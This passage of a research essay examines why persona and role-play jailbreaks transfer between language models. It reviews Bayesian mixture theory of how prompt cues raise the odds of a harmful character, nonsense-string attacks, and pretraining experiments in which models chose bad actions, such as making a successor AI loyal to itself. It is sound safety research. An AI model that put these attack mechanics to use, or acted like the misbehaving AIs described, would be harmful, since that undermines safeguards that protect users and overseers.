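There is some evidence that post-training changes more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude likes and a harmful one that it dislikes. In 88% of Claude's continuations, the coin landed on the side that led to the task it likes, and in 1% it landed on the other side. Across many versions of the test, the base model split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text in the user's turn. Other researchers have found internal features that appear only after post-training, including some related to refusal, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the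 total.

Nonsense strings are hard for the theory to explain, since they give no obvious reason to think that the Assistant would help with a crime. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings exploit faults in the network, so that it still simulates the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to getting a story's author drunk. Once a string has made the reply open agreeably, the most likely continuation is to comply.

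This explanation may keep the theory viable, but it weakens the argument from transfer. Nonsense strings also transfer between models, and if faults in the simulation can carry over, transfer alone can't show that the models share characters.

### A prompt as evidence about the speaker

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the idea of selecting a character into mathematics. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

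P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt s changes the odds between the two parts by Bayes' rule:

odds after the prompt = (α ÷ (1 − α)) × (P₋(s) ÷ P₊(s)).

Several weak cues can together overcome a large initial advantage for the Assistant. Suppose the odds are 1 to 999 that the speaker is a pirate instead of the Assistant, and the prompt contains seven independent cues, each three times as likely in a pirate's conversation as in the Assistant's. The cues multiply the odds by 3⁷ = 2,187, so the odds become 2,187 to 999, and the probability of a pirate is 2,187 ÷ 3,186, or about 69%. Six cues would give 42%, and ten would give 98%.

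The main theorem generalises this. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the ill-behaved part averages γ or worse, where γ is negative. They also assume that each sentence drawn from that part adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(s) ÷ P₊(s). Then some prompt of about

(1 ÷ β) × (log(1 ÷ α) + log(1 ÷ ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, however small ε is. Unless training reduces α to exactly zero, such a prompt exists.

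Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour much rarer adds little to it. A thousandfold reduction in α adds 6.9 ÷ β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for Llama models, which gives at most about 1.4 extra sentences. Sampling n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n) ÷ β sentences.

In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, researchers used a copy of the chat model fine-tuned to express disagreeable attitudes as a stand-in for P₋. The ordinary chat model came to behave like the copy after about three sentences of the copy's text, close to the length they had estimated. A standard system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. β was about five times larger for the chat model than for its base model, so they conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from other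 behaviour. If training reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a million while multiplying β by five, the log(1 ÷ α) part of the required length would fall by 60%.

The theorem concerns one model, but the same formula implies that transfer requires the ratio P₋(s) ÷ P₊(s) to be large in both models, which similar training text could cause. Transfer also depends on the starting odds. In a second model with the same pirate but starting odds of 1 to 99,999, the same seven cues would raise the pirate's probability to only about 2%. Two models with identical characters could therefore respond very differently to the same persona prompt, perhaps because one developer did more safety training.

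A prompt could also work on two models whose other characters differ. Its ratio can be large simply because the Assistant would be very unlikely to say anything like it.

### Where real models depart from the mixture

Any distribution over text can be written as a mixture, as Wolf and colleagues point out, for example by sorting its sources into two groups. Writing a model this way therefore does not show that it contains characters. The ill-behaved component could represent a single villainous character or text from thousands of unrelated rude websites, and the mathematics would be the same.

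The seven cues in the pirate example were independent, but real cues overlap. If a speaker has already said "arr", a later "matey" adds little evidence that they are a pirate. The theorem allows this overlap, but it requires each new sentence to keep adding evidence, however long the prompt becomes. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version in which the added evidence gradually declines.

The theorem also assumes that the ill-behaved part behaves badly after any prompt, but real characters have limits. In one experiment mentioned earlier, a model prompted to be evil still refused all of the most harmful requests. The formula also gives a sentence's evidence the same weight wherever it comes in the conversation, but in the conversations Lu and colleagues studied, a model's distance from the Assistant depended mostly on the user's latest message.

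The experiments on Llama measured attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and the theorem covers only the score of the next sentence. They support the claim that a prompt can change the views a model voices better than the claim that it can get a long, dangerous answer.

### Following an instruction to act

A model playing a villain may only be doing what the user asked. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attribute many jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some requests make it hard to do all three. Wei and colleagues count the best-known role-play jailbreak of the time as an example, partly because it gives detailed instructions for playing the part. The Assistant could then be following those instructions without any change to its own character.

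If so, persona attacks should transfer between any models that follow instructions well, whichever characters they know. Instructions that involve no character should also work, and they do. Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests using instructions that covered only the wording of its reply. When they reversed the instructions, it answered none of the requests. Danilov and colleagues found that a model playing a janitor keeps many of the Assistant's internal features, which also fits this explanation.

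Obedience is a better explanation for why models play a character than for what the character says. In the example from Lu and colleagues, the prompt told Qwen to play a tax-evading businessman, but Qwen had to supply the idea that such a man would recommend shell companies. Even if models play the character because they are obedient, their portrayals might be similar because they learned about similar people.

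*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that characters are involved. In models fine-tuned to be evil, successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated an internal direction for evil, while plain harmful requests that failed did not. But the two groups of prompts differed in both persona and success, so it is unclear which explains the difference in activation. A model trained to be evil may also take on an evil character more easily than an ordinary chatbot does.

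A fairer test would compare persona prompts with equally long and demanding instructions that describe no character. If both transferred equally well, the character would be contributing little to the transfer.

### The same gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues call their other explanation mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for this from attacks that combine several known techniques. Role-play could be one of the forms that safety training covers poorly. If this is true of many developers' safety training, a persona prompt will work on all their models, even if each model plays a different character.

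Transfer should then depend mainly on safety training. The small models that Chang and colleagues trained fit this prediction. They were trained on the same safety examples, and strong prompts transferred well between them even when their pretraining data differed.

Pretraining also affected which template worked best, but this doesn't support the claim that models learned the same characters, because the best template often differed even between models pretrained on the same text.

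Angell and colleagues argue that gaps in safety training do not fully explain transfer, because training one model on another's harmless answers was enough to increase it. However, this may also have changed the trained model's safety behaviour.

Internal measurements suggest that role-play does more than weaken refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that a role-play attack adds a direction to a model's activations that is separate from the refusal direction. In one test, the attack succeeded 38.0% of the time when the researchers only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only removed the role-play direction, and 17.5% when they did both. If role-play only weakened refusal, we would not expect removing its direction to help once refusal had been strengthened.

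In every non-transformer model tested, the role-play direction pointed partly against the refusal direction, while in the transformers (the design behind most current chatbots) it pointed partly the same way. The same kind of attack can therefore have different internal effects in different models.

### Models trained on one another's outputs

Models could also share weaknesses because some were trained on the answers of others. If so, attacks should transfer best between those models. The results from 2023 fit this poorly, since GPT-4's persona prompts succeeded least often on Vicuna, the only target trained on ChatGPT's answers.

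The distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues fits better, but only for models from different families. When they trained a small Llama model on a larger Llama's answers, the two became hardly any more alike, probably because they already had much in common. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a model's internal representations help predict which attacks will transfer to versions fine-tuned from it. But the starting model in one main test, Llama-2-7B-chat, had already been through safety training, so the inherited weakness may not have come from pretraining.

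Models can also learn from one another during pretraining, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text. Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that newer ones adopt. Two recent models might therefore write an AI villain's dialogue in similar ways because both were trained on the output of the same older chatbot. They would then have learned the character in pretraining, but not entirely from human writing.

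### Shared meanings

Perhaps models share an understanding of language in general, and characters have no special role in transfer. Any two models that understand the word "ruthless" will respond to it in somewhat similar ways. If so, attacks written in ordinary prose should transfer whether or not they contain a character, and the general similarity between two models should predict which attacks work on both.

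The results of Angell and colleagues fit this explanation well, because most of the attacks described no particular character, and similarity between models on everyday instructions helped to predict transfer.

Lu and colleagues' character maps give some evidence that models learned the same characters, but the main component that all three models share only separates Assistant-like characters from the rest.

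The lower-ranked components give little reason to expect the same villain in each model. Qwen's third component has the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler at one end and caregivers and healers at the other. Llama's runs from idealists and altruists to robots and mathematicians, and Gemma's separates solitary scholars, such as the archaeologist, from teachers and tutors. Criminals therefore form an obvious group only in Qwen's leading components, though Llama and Gemma may group them along a later component.

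Even the Assistant character differs between models. Lu and colleagues found that the traits closest to Gemma's Assistant included calm and methodical, while Qwen's was more pensive and educational and Llama's was patient and diplomatic. Post-training could have produced these differences, but they still show that models can share the broad idea of a character while differing in its details.

Knowing what words mean is also hard to separate from knowing characters, because part of understanding "smuggler" is knowing what smugglers tend to want and how they might talk. None of the experiments in the table tested whether similarity between models' characters predicts the transfer of persona attacks better than general similarity between the models does.

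### Judges that count mild or empty replies

Some apparent transfer may come from generous scoring, since it often shrinks under a stricter judge. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges greatly overstated transfer because they often counted replies as successes merely for not being refusals. The evolved personas of Zhang and colleagues likewise transferred much better when success was measured by refusals than by harmful content.

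Scoring can't fully explain the results, though, because the judge that Lu and colleagues used usually agreed with a human rater, and it flagged harmful content in most replies to the persona attacks.

Mild replies can be better evidence about characters than dangerous ones. Two models that give the same recipe for a poison may only have learned it from the same chemistry book. If both answer a neutral question with a bigot's opinions because the prompt described a bigot, they probably learned similar ideas about bigots. A judge that counts opinions as harm may overstate the danger of an attack but still detect the evidence required for the second premise.

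The evidence supports a weaker version of that premise. Different models seem to have learned a similar rough distinction between the Assistant and what is unlike it, and they have learned similar things about familiar types of people. There is much less evidence that they have learned the same particular villains, or that such villains are the main reason attacks transfer.

### Did the characters come from pretraining?

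Base models provide some evidence for the third premise. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the activations of both base and instruction-trained models. The paper interprets this to mean that post-training reorganises access to these representations without creating them, as the persona selection model would predict. However, recognising an emotion is much simpler than simulating a whole character.

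Moskvoretskii and colleagues came closer to comparing characters across model families. They sorted the evil text written by OLMo-3 and Apertus into four kinds, by whether the harm came from self-interest, wounded pride, idealism or sadism. The two models produced a similar mix, and sadism became more common in both as pretraining went on. This suggests that different training data can produce similar ideas of evil. But the researchers say the kinds that appeared were partly due to the prompts, which were similar for both models.

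A controlled experiment has to change the training text, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

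The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
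|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even in situations they didn't describe, while documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect that did not extend to new situations.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. So pretraining text about a kind of character can affect how a model later plays that character. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues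 suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

Each condition had only one training run, which used about 20,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. The two-choice questions measured which action a model selected, not whether it would carry out that action.

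The timing of training data also matters for the third premise. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good documents only in a short final stage worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models chose the bad action 15.2% of the time when the documents were added only in the final stage and 13.2% when they were added throughout. Developers often use their own carefully selected data late in training. If that data has an outsized influence on characters, two models trained on much the same web text could still end up with different characters.

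### Similar experiments

Other researchers have tried teaching values through documents instead of example conversations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents, then using post-training to attach the resulting persona to the Assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents about compassion for animals with question-and-answer pairs on the same theme. The model that read documents trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison isn't equal.

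*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that the existing evidence on how well such lessons last is mixed. In some experiments the effects survived later reinforcement learning, but in others they were weaker when the model had to resist pressure or when later training conflicted with them.

These experiments mostly try to improve the Assistant, while a persona attack relies on the other characters a model can play. Improving the Assistant may leave those characters unchanged. Tice and colleagues did not test persona attacks, but they found that training on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect their models from emergent misalignment.

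Researchers could test directly whether shared characters explain transfer by pretraining two models on different stories. In one model's stories, swindlers would be charming and talkative, and in the other's, they would be sullen and secretive. Both models would get the same safety training. Researchers would then develop persona prompts against the first model and try them on the second. If the prompts worked equally well on both, shared characters would be a poor explanation of transfer. If they worked much less well on the second model, and prompts without characters showed no such drop, the case for shared characters would be far stronger than it is now.
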